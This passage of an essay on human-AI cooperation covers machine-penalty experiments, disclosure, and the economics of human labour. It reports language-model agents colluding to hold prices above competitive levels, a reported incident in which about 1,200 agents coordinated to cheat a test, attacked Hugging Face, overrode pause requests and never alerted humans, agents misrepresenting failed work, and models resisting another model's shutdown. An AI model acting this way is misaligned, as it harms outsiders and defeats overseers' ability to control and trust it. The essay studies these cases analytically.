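Most research on the machine penalty treats people's reluctance as the obstacle. The last column of the table of breakdowns shows that when cooperation collapsed, a person had nearly always defected first. This suggests a second obstacle, that people are often less dependable than the machine.

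Defecting was usually a mistake for the person, because GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. Someone who defected in every round could expect 105 points a match, compared with 150 from steady cooperation. Yet without chat, "always defect" was the strategy that best fit the choices of about 40% of people.

It also lowers the partner's payoff. An AI agent that cooperated in every round would average 30 × 0.85 = 25.5 with people who cooperate 85% of the time, compared with 30 with an agent that always cooperates. With people who cooperate 49% of the time, it would average 14.7, less than the 17 it could get from mutual defection. An agent that can choose its partners would have good reason to prefer other agents, even if people had just as much to offer.

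People's one advantage was that they forgave more easily. When the players couldn't talk, the AI punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and usually kept punishing until the match ended. People punished for fewer rounds and often let a defection pass. In a long relationship where mistakes happen, a forgiving partner could be worth more than one that punishes promptly, but these matches lasted only five rounds on average.

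The stakes were also low. Each point was worth 8 pence, so one successful defection gained a player 56 pence, or 8 pence on average because only one of the seven matches counted for payment. People may defect less casually when a real contract or job depends on their choice, but someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would gain them 56 pence might not keep it when the gain is £50,000.

Other comparisons suggest that many models cooperate more steadily than people. In a 2022 study, people cooperated 56% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models on the same game. Three cooperated at least 87% of the time in both conditions, and one, Qwen, never defected. This was a high-school project with little data,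 but Anwar and Georgalos cite several larger studies in which language models cooperated much more than people.

Qwen's steady cooperation has a drawback. People who stop cooperating when partners keep changing have noticed that a stranger can cheat and leave, but Qwen's choices apparently did not account for that risk. Newer models also can't be counted on to cooperate as steadily. Nearly all the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their own points defected in one-off games.

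### Mixed groups

Much cooperation takes place in groups, where it can be hard to see who did what. In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut's *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one bot each received 100 tokens a round and could contribute any number of them to a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore produced 1.5 tokens for the group but returned only 0.375 to the giver. The experimenters told some participants that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

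The label made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants contributed. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. Participants responded to how much the group had given in total in the previous round. The label also made no difference when participants later played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone from their group.

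The likely reason is that players saw only the group's total, so nobody could reward or blame the AI for what it gave. The bot's behavior also had no clear effect on what people gave, whether it gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing. When a bot kept its 100 tokens, each of the others received 37.5 fewer tokens that round, but they apparently did not give less in response. Groups that hide individual contributions may accept AI members easily and have trouble noticing when one of them is free-riding.

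People were also in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. The penalty appeared in that study and disappeared only when players could both reward and punish each other. Punishment alone reduced it. Adding one AI agent to a workplace team may therefore not change how people cooperate, even if they cooperate differently when most of the team is software.

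### Competing to be chosen

In all these games, the experimenter assigned the partners. When people can choose their partners, machines also compete with humans to be chosen. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up such a competition in three studies with 975 people, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*.

In each round, a person called the selector had 10 points and faced two candidates. She could ask both the same question, read their replies, and then either keep her points or invest them all in one candidate. Invested points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots. The bots ran GPT-4o and were given no advice on how to play. The experimenters kept reshuffling everyone anonymously, so no candidate could build a personal reputation.

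The bots were much better partners. In the first study they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people, and their returns varied less and matched their promises more closely. They were also easy to spot, because their messages were two and a half times as long as people's.

Selectors who didn't know about the bots didn't notice the difference between bots and people. They chose people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, and expected roughly the same return from each. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues explain this as misattribution, in which a generous bot raised selectors' opinion of everyone, including the people, and a stingy person lowered it. Selectors would have done better by picking whoever wrote more.

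The second study added a condition in which icons showed who was a bot. At first this hurt the bots, and then it helped them:

| Bots disclosed | Chose a person | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Last five of ten rounds | 39% | 54% |

The early preference for people was a fairly pure machine penalty, since selectors didn't expect the bots to return less. Selectors dropped this preference once they had seen the results. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found no such bias at the start of a repeated trust game, but there too people came to trust the AI more than they trusted other people, and they tolerated more uncooperative behaviour from it.

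The human candidates did little to compete with the bots, partly because matching them would have meant keeping fewer points each time they were chosen. A candidate who returned 11.4 of the 30 points kept 18.6. One who matched the bots would have kept 10.9, so selectors would have had to choose her 1.7 times as often for her to earn the same. She couldn't expect that without a personal reputation, because her generosity would mostly have improved selectors' view of human candidates in general, which other human candidates could then exploit. In the second study, people returned less as the game went on, and their earnings held up. In the third, which lasted 18 rounds, their earnings fell in the second half.

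People might still lose to less generous bots. GPT-4o's makers trained it to be agreeable, and Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues got similar behaviour from five other leading models, but a company that sends out an agent to make money could tell it to keep more. A bot that reliably returned 13 points instead of 19 would still be a better partner than people who return 11, and it would keep 17 for its owner. People could match 13 far more easily than 19, so less generous machines would narrow the gap without necessarily reversing it.

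The selectors in these studies were people, and many of them initially preferred human candidates. An AI agent choosing between H and another agent might not have that preference, and it would probably learn in fewer than ten rounds which kind of candidate gave better returns.

### What follows for disclosure

The 2019 experiment seemed to leave an awkward choice between honesty and cooperation. Commenting on it in *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, Rovatsos (2019) asked whether AI systems should ever be allowed to conceal what they are for our own benefit. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared such concealment to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen so that prejudice doesn't make them reject good musicians. They also recognized that a bot can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy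 of being deceived.

Later results weaken the case for hiding from people that their partner is a machine. Anwar and Georgalos's participants knew they were facing an AI, and after talking with it they cooperated at least as much as they did with people they had talked to. Agreeing on a rule with the AI seems to have removed the drop in cooperation with known bots, which an experimenter's advice had failed to do in 2019. However, the two experiments also differed in their bots, their participants and much else.

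Hiding which candidates are bots also leaves selectors worse off. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports that in the second partner-choice study, selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots earned 3.9 points a round less than they would have with the best available choice. Those who did know earned 2.7 points less. In the longer third study, selectors who weren't told which candidates were bots increasingly stopped investing in anyone.

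An AI that can pass as human to help people can also be used to defraud them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested this in a study of romance scams, in which fraudsters build up a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted an AI posing as a human more than a human operator following the same instructions, and 46% did what the AI asked, also a higher share than for the human. When the researchers later revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants could say which, but by then a real victim would have lost the money.

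The European Union's AI Act requires telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and the evidence mostly supports this rule. The resulting drop in cooperation looks temporary or avoidable if people can talk to the machine, see how it behaves and compare it with the alternatives. In the 2019 experiment, people could only watch how a single partner behaved, and cooperation stayed lower for all 50 rounds.

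But disclosure doesn't make people more reliable, even if it addresses their reluctance. If anything, it makes their unreliability easier to see. While the bots were hidden, human candidates shared the credit for the bots' generosity, and they lost that credit once icons identified the bots. Disclosure can therefore hurt people who hope to be chosen as partners, even though it helps those doing the choosing.

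Someone in H's position would do better with a track record of her own. Selectors in the partner-choice experiments could see which of two groups a candidate belonged to, but they could not identify dependable individuals within either group. A person who always returned 20 points therefore looked the same as one who returned nothing. A broker who could show that she had kept her last 200 agreements would not have to be judged by how the average human behaves. If an AI agent is choosing the partner, somebody also has to make sure that it interprets such records sensibly. The agents in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games mostly failed to do so.

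## Recognising cooperation among machines that shuts people out

A good record helps H, the freight broker, only if the agents she deals with are free to choose her. If they have agreed among themselves to avoid her, or never to pay her more than a fixed amount, her record makes no difference. Such an agreement takes the same skills as any other cooperation. Economists call cooperation at the expense of people outside the deal *collusion*.

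A loss to someone outside the deal doesn't by itself show that machines are shutting people out. Suppose that A, the ordering system, and B, the supplier's sales system, start combining half-empty loads. H, a broker, arranges fewer trips and earns less, but the shops and the supplier save fuel, and she can still look for other clients. Now suppose that every ordering and sales system in town agrees to pay brokers no more than 1.1. H loses again, but nobody saves fuel. The owners of the systems gain only what the brokers lose, and H can't find other clients because every possible client has joined the agreement.

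| What to ask | Suggests ordinary cooperation | Suggests collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The parties themselves, who gain by producing more or wasting less | Outsiders, whose losses pay for the gain |
| Could those affected see the deal and accept it? | They knew the terms and could go elsewhere | They didn't know, or had no alternative |
| Did anyone ask a person? | The agents raised doubtful cases with someone responsible | The agents settled such cases among themselves |

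Firms have good reasons to keep some deals private, and an agent that asked a person about every purchase would be of little use. Cost is probably the best place to start when looking for cooperation that shuts people out, because it can often be measured.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists study collusion with a pricing game. In each round, several sellers set their prices at the same time, and the cheaper ones get more of the customers. The *competitive price* is the one at which no seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. If they all charge more than that, they can all earn more, but each could then increase its earnings in that round by undercutting the others. For the sellers, this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high counts as cooperating, while the customers can only pay the higher prices or buy less.

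In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and updates its estimate of what each one earns. After enough training, they responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again. But they needed long and costly training, and rivals could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them.

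Language models don't have those drawbacks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits. Each was told to pursue long-run profit, but its instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive level.

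Small differences in the instructions changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. One version included a repeated reminder that the agent should do nothing to undermine profits, while another included a statement that a lower price usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices and to joint profits close to those of a monopolist. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition.

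The researchers also rewound the experiment to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices were then substantially higher than without the change. This is good evidence that such notes help cause the high prices and don't merely accompany them.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 for a product that cost the sellers 1. Their formula for demand implies a competitive price of about 1.473, which makes it possible to work out what buyers lose in each round:

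| | At the competitive price | At GPT-5.2's average price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.79 |
| Units sold by both firms | 94.3 | 82.2 |
| Joint profit | 44.6 | 65.0 |

Buyers pay 0.317 more for each of the 82.2 units they still buy, or 26.1 in total. They also lose roughly 2.2 by giving up about 12 units that were worth more to them than the competitive price. Buyers therefore lose 28.3, while the sellers gain only 20.4. The sellers cooperated successfully with each other, but sellers and buyers together ended up 7.9 worse off than if the sellers had competed.

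Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid a wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

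Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of the same product often match each other in competitive markets too. The gap between price and cost is stronger evidence, as is what happens after a price cut. Fish and colleagues' agents responded to a cut with lower prices for several rounds, and the response faded over time. If prices return to a level well above cost after each cut, the sellers are probably holding them there.

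### What makes collusion harder

Real sellers differ more than two copies of GPT-4 do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much those differences matter, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Most of the agents were "patient", meaning they were instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
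|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one that looks only to the short term | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Adding sellers eventually broke up the collusion, although three sellers gained even more from it than two did. Mixing different kinds of seller also helped buyers, except when the sellers differed only in model size. Then the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Agents on GPT-5-mini also changed their behaviour when Keppo and colleagues explicitly told them to avoid collusion, which a firm could easily try.

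Keppo and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Five sellers may not be a safe number for newer models, because Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight. Anthropic did not publish the price levels, so the two results are hard to compare.

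How a firm connects a model to its market may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes every customer and high prices should be hardest to sustain. Of 28 pairings of ordinary learning algorithms, 25 ended close to the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds. Language-model agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.

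In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price and the other sold just below it, without either having to propose the arrangement. Both prices stayed well above cost. An inspector who read the instructions and checked which model each firm used would miss this, so Bichler and colleagues argue that audits also have to cover how firms deploy their agents. They avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in law, though buyers pay the same price whether or not anyone made an agreement.

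Sellers can also avoid competing by splitting up the market, as language-model sellers that could offer several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). A customer would still see several firms but might have little choice for any one product.

In all these games, the extra profit would go to the sellers' owners, who may not know how their agents earned it. If they are happy with the results, they have little reason to find out.

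### The agents that found each other

The pricing agents were doing a job they had been given, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI formed a large organisation that nobody had asked for. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

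About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that seemed impossible, so they worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to look for something useful.

One agent asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger computing budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that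 started with this coordinator.

The agents also developed rules. "HOLD" meant that others should wait, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and a shared resource could have an "owner", the only agent allowed to change it. Two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes, and others copied them. After some agents posted under other agents' names, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who wrote a message.

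Sometimes the rules worked fairly well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent with a riskier plan allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work.

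Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing the test. The group wanted to run experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its task, so the coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters looked mainly for agents with little budget left. Many of the volunteers also believed that they had already spoiled their score, which made the sacrifice smaller. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, until a fellow agent told it that the result would save hundreds.

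### Nobody asked a person

Hugging Face and OpenAI were harmed most, and neither had agreed to any of this. Some people at OpenAI could have anticipated this, because a team there had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

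Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although they didn't look for one. The agents in Anthropic's coding dispute, by contrast, often asked for a human to step in after calling a truce.

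Agents with doubts tended to raise them on the message board. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it, saying the email would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, so their ethical limits had not disappeared. But in a properly run organisation, a question like the one about the email would have gone to someone outside the group with the power to stop the whole project.

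This suggests that an operator could check how often agents bring a problem to a person, since a long, difficult project in which they never ask a question should cause some concern. The operator could also check whose refusal actually stops the work. On the message board, other agents could sometimes stop a plan, while the people responsible for the test didn't know there was one.

A large caveat to these findings is that Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise it, and those agents made errors that took some time to catch. The message count is fairly reliable, but claims about why the agents they studied acted as they did are much less certain.

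### Why would an agent sacrifice itself?

Taking part in the attack needs little explanation. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and could assign each any number of motives. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Most apparently expected to benefit. The sacrifices are harder to explain, because an agent that ends its own run can't benefit from what the others learn.

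In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible reasons. Companies train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep asking. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of stories about solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards agents for what their group achieves.

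Training with group rewards could teach agents to sacrifice their own success for the group's. Suppose that five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their task, so the group can expect 0.5 solutions. If one agent gives up its task to run an experiment that raises the others' chances to 30%, the group can expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 solutions. An agent rewarded only for its own solution should refuse, because its chance falls from 10% to zero. If every agent's reward is the group's total, the sacrifice raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.2, and training will reinforce it. Kin selection can favour animals that die for their relatives in much the same way.

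OpenAI's account supports part of this. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. Its technical report adds that in rare cases agents had improvised ways to communicate during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. This shows that the agents had learned to cooperate, but not that they had learned to put the group's score ahead of their own.

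They may also simply have obeyed one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. *Liquid intelligence* offers the related but unproven idea that training gives a model little reason to separate its own text from another agent's, so it may absorb another agent's message into its plans as if it were its own. That could also explain why so few agents thought of reporting the others.

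If agents had learned to value the group's success, they should sacrifice more when the result would help more of the others, but if they were obeying or being agreeable, they should sacrifice more when the others push harder. The transcripts contain examples of both. Several agents volunteered for risky experiments before the coordinator took an interest in them, and one that still hoped to pass weighed the benefit to the others against its own risk and cancelled its experiment. Others gave in only under pressure.

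The agents could be imitating human solidarity, which would fit their talk of altruism and the "collective". But imitation doesn't explain differences between models as well, since they all learn from human writing. For instance, most of the Anthropic models in Eichhorn and colleagues' tests posted nothing on the optional message board. Such differences suggest that how each company trains its models plays a part.

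A clearer test would vary the value of the experiment and the pressure on the volunteer separately. The best remedy depends on the result. OpenAI is developing training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should work well if the agents were too obedient. If they had instead learned to serve their group, which apparently didn't include the people at OpenAI and Hugging Face, it would be more important to change who belongs to it.

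### A preference for machine-made offers

Agents could also shut people out without any agreement or message board, if each one slightly preferred what other machines produce. Laurito and colleagues tested for such a preference in *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025). They asked language models to choose products, academic papers and films based on descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to choose those with AI-written descriptions.

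The AI-written descriptions may simply have been better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also asked people to judge the texts, and the people favoured the AI versions less strongly than the models did. But only a small group took part, and human taste is an imperfect measure of quality. The models in the study, such as GPT-4, are also old by now. Even if the preference is real, it may be for a style of writing rather than for machines as such, in which case H could avoid the problem by having a model write her offers.

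A mild preference could still lose her a lot of work if she didn't. If her offers were as good as her rivals' but agents chose the AI-written one 60% of the time, she would win 40 contracts out of every 100 instead of 50. She would lose a fifth of her business without anyone deciding to exclude her.

Models may also favour each other more directly. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments in which models tried to stop people from shutting down other models. These scenarios were built around a threatened shutdown, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen in ordinary work.

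A preference for AI-written offers is easier to check for. An operator can show the agent two versions of H's offer with the same price and terms, one in her own words and one rewritten by a model, each mixed in with rival offers. If H wins more often with the rewritten version, the agent is choosing partly by the wording.

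## Working out what people still contribute

Even agents that judged every offer fairly could drop H, the freight broker, if she added too little. Economists have long argued, correctly, that there is always something to gain from trading with her, even if AI systems are better at everything she does, but her share of that gain can be too small to live on.

### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

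Suppose an AI system can produce 100 units of code or 50 units of care in an hour, and a person can produce 1 unit of code or 2 of care. The AI produces far more of both. But for each unit of care it provides, it gives up 2 units of code, while the person gives up only half a unit, so she has a *comparative advantage* in care.

Suppose a person and an AI trade one unit of code for one unit of care. The person produces 2 units of care in an hour and trades them for 2 units of code, when she could have written only 1 herself in that time. The AI gives 2 units of code for the care, and would have had to give up 4 to produce that care itself. Both are better off at any rate between half a unit and 2 units of code per unit of care.

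This assumes that the AI has to choose between code and care. If its owner can run another copy for 10 cents an hour, and that copy provides 50 units of care in that time, each unit costs 0.2 cents. Nobody will then pay the person more than 0.4 cents for an hour's work. She still has a comparative advantage in care, since an hour of coding would earn her only 0.1 cents. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food.

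In this example, the most she can earn is always 2/50, or 4%, of the price of an hour of AI time:

| Price of an hour of AI time | Cost of a unit of care from the AI | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| $35 | 70 cents | $1.40 |
| $100 | $2 | $4 |

The bottom row shows what happens when computing power is scarce and nobody can run more AI. If code sells for $1 a unit, an hour of AI time earns $100 from coding, so its owner won't switch it to care work for less than $100 an hour.

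The middle row is close to the current price of a leading model. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in a set of benchmarks, or about $35 an hour. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the model's price. But prices are falling, and Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for this model than for the previous version. The 25-to-1 gap in care is also made up, so the table shows how the limit works and is not a forecast of anyone's wage.

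Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 economics blog post reposted with clarifications in 2026, makes the hopeful case that people can keep well-paid work. Suppose some computing power could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. It makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and hire the human doctor. The writer argues that this stays true however much computing power there is, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. Econlib, an economics website, similarly argues that people will still have a role because they are limited by time, while AI is limited by computing power.

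The blog post also explains how this could fail. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human attention, and motor vehicles made better use of both. People need energy and land, and AI could bid up the price of either. The writer therefore favours legal limits on data centres' use of both.

### If AI could do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where this leads in the long run, assuming that AI can do any job given enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts probably aren't.

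If AI wrote all the code and left some bottleneck work to people, code would become increasingly plentiful while the amount of human work stayed the same. Each extra unit of that work would become more valuable, until it was worth using AI for it too. AI would therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. This doesn't contradict the theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one side is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their prices.

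People's wages then depend on how much computing power it would take to replace them, as the table shows. Those who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than that computing power would cost, because if they earned more, automating their work would be cheaper.

Wages stay above zero, but labour's share of income goes to zero. At the 4% rate, 100 hours of human work are worth 4 hours of AI time. If the economy also has 4 hours of AI time, people earn half of all income. If it has 396, they earn 1%, at the same hourly wage. So labour's share can fall even when wages don't. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the science, where his equations imply that wages rise as technology improves, but more slowly than total output.

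Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. But he acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources. Epoch AI's article predicts that land and energy will become scarce in this way. Its guess is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends or welfare.

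Other economists question whether AI will do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task always needs people, labour can keep a fixed share of income permanently. Scarce land could undo that result too. In a simulation in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), some tasks always remain beyond AI, but a fixed resource limits how much capital the economy can build up. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce.

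*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out that computing power may not keep growing quickly. Processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. But the reply reports that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computing power would have. If AI needs less computing power to do H's job, the limit on her wage can fall even while chips remain scarce.

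*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo's title by arguing that people will be missed. On this view, the need to check AI's work limits growth more than the cost of automation does, and an economy that runs more agents than people can check will fill up with work that only looks useful. The argument depends on AI remaining bad at checking AI's work.

### How much AI can do alone today

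The best evidence on how close AI is to doing whole jobs comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on real freelance work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the test works. It has 240 projects from the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

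The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% by November, with the next best model at 21.3%.

These figures also affect whether it pays to use AI at all. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the July test had a spending limit of $150 per project for the leading model. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would lower that cost to about $360.

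Someone still has to check which projects succeeded. The test's developers tried using AI judges, which overestimated one model's success rate by a factor of about 2.5 and another's by nearly 3. One model submitted a fake image of a 3D design, and the only way to notice was to open the design file. A client who relied on an AI judge would have accepted a lot of unusable work, so people still contributed by checking the work, even when AI did the whole project.

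Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards an employee would have to meet. One model set up an experiment so badly that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard.

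Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the AI's work on every task, so a person had to check and repair each one. The score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the staff had only 35% of their work left. Epoch AI has partly handed over one job, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets them right the first time. A person can thus be necessary to every task while AI steadily improves, and then quite suddenly stop being necessary. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, if new algorithms are what limits automation, workers with a scarce skill can earn extra until AI can do the last of their tasks, and then their wages drop at once.

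Neither test compares a person working with AI to AI working alone, which would show whether people add anything. A fair comparison would also subtract the cost of the person's time. Epoch AI's results suggest that people still add something in that kind of work, since the AI's output wasn't good enough without them. Some work also falls outside both tests. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. H's job includes a good deal of the latter.

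### Trading with ants

If people's work does become nearly worthless, AI systems might have no reason to deal with them, a point often summarized as "we don't trade with ants." The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of that debate.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks it is a mistake to compare people dealing with AI to ants dealing with us. Ants could do plenty of useful things for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or reporting smoke behind a wall. She estimates that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return, and an ant might not remember the deal five minutes later. AI systems can talk to us, so they would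 not have this problem.

Ants can do things that we can't, but we can't communicate with them. With AI, the problem could instead be that people aren't useful, because AI may eventually be able to do everything we can. Grace accepts that we would then be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. She expects people to have niche uses for a while before that, and notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. For example, if we could talk to the ants in a kitchen, we might offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving.

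But nobody would pay the ants more than it costs to get rid of them. The same limit applies to people's *consent*. If builders want to run a data centre's power line across a woman's field, and going around it would cost $50,000, her consent is worth at most $50,000 to them. If they could ignore her, it would be worth nothing. An AI-only group therefore loses by going without people's consent only where proceeding without it is costly. It is mostly the law that makes it costly, which is why a rule requiring H's consent was worth so much more to her than her work.

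### What else people bring

*Ownership* could matter more than work, since Restrepo expects most income to go to whoever owns the computing power. If H owned the only computer that could run A and B, the ordering and sales systems, they could make nothing without her. The most she could ask for would then rise from 2 to the whole 12. If A and B could rent another computer for 1, they could make 9 without her, and she could ask for at most 3.

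A group made up only of AIs would need computers but not their owners, because a computer runs just as well whoever owns it. The Noahpinion post raises the concern that AI systems might one day demand to own the computers themselves. Most people also own little or no computing power. Restrepo suggests treating it as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power, which might make such sharing harder to achieve.

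*Legal authority* matters wherever the law requires a person to sign a contract, hold a licence or answer for damage. An AI-only group couldn't do that business. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that taking on liability will remain a human role. But one person could sign for thousands of agents, and if many people were willing to do it, each would be easy to replace and competition would push the fee down. A signatory who has to pay for any damage is in a stronger position, because few people could afford the risk.

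People's *judgment of what people want* is valuable to any group that makes things for people. The AI judges' mistakes and the unplayable games that Anthropic's agents built show that AI can't yet replace it. A group of agents that produced only for other agents wouldn't need it. Even a group that served people might need to ask only a few thousand of them, leaving everyone else out of the decision. A person is harder to leave out when the question is what she herself wants, because she can change her mind and the group won't know until she tells it.

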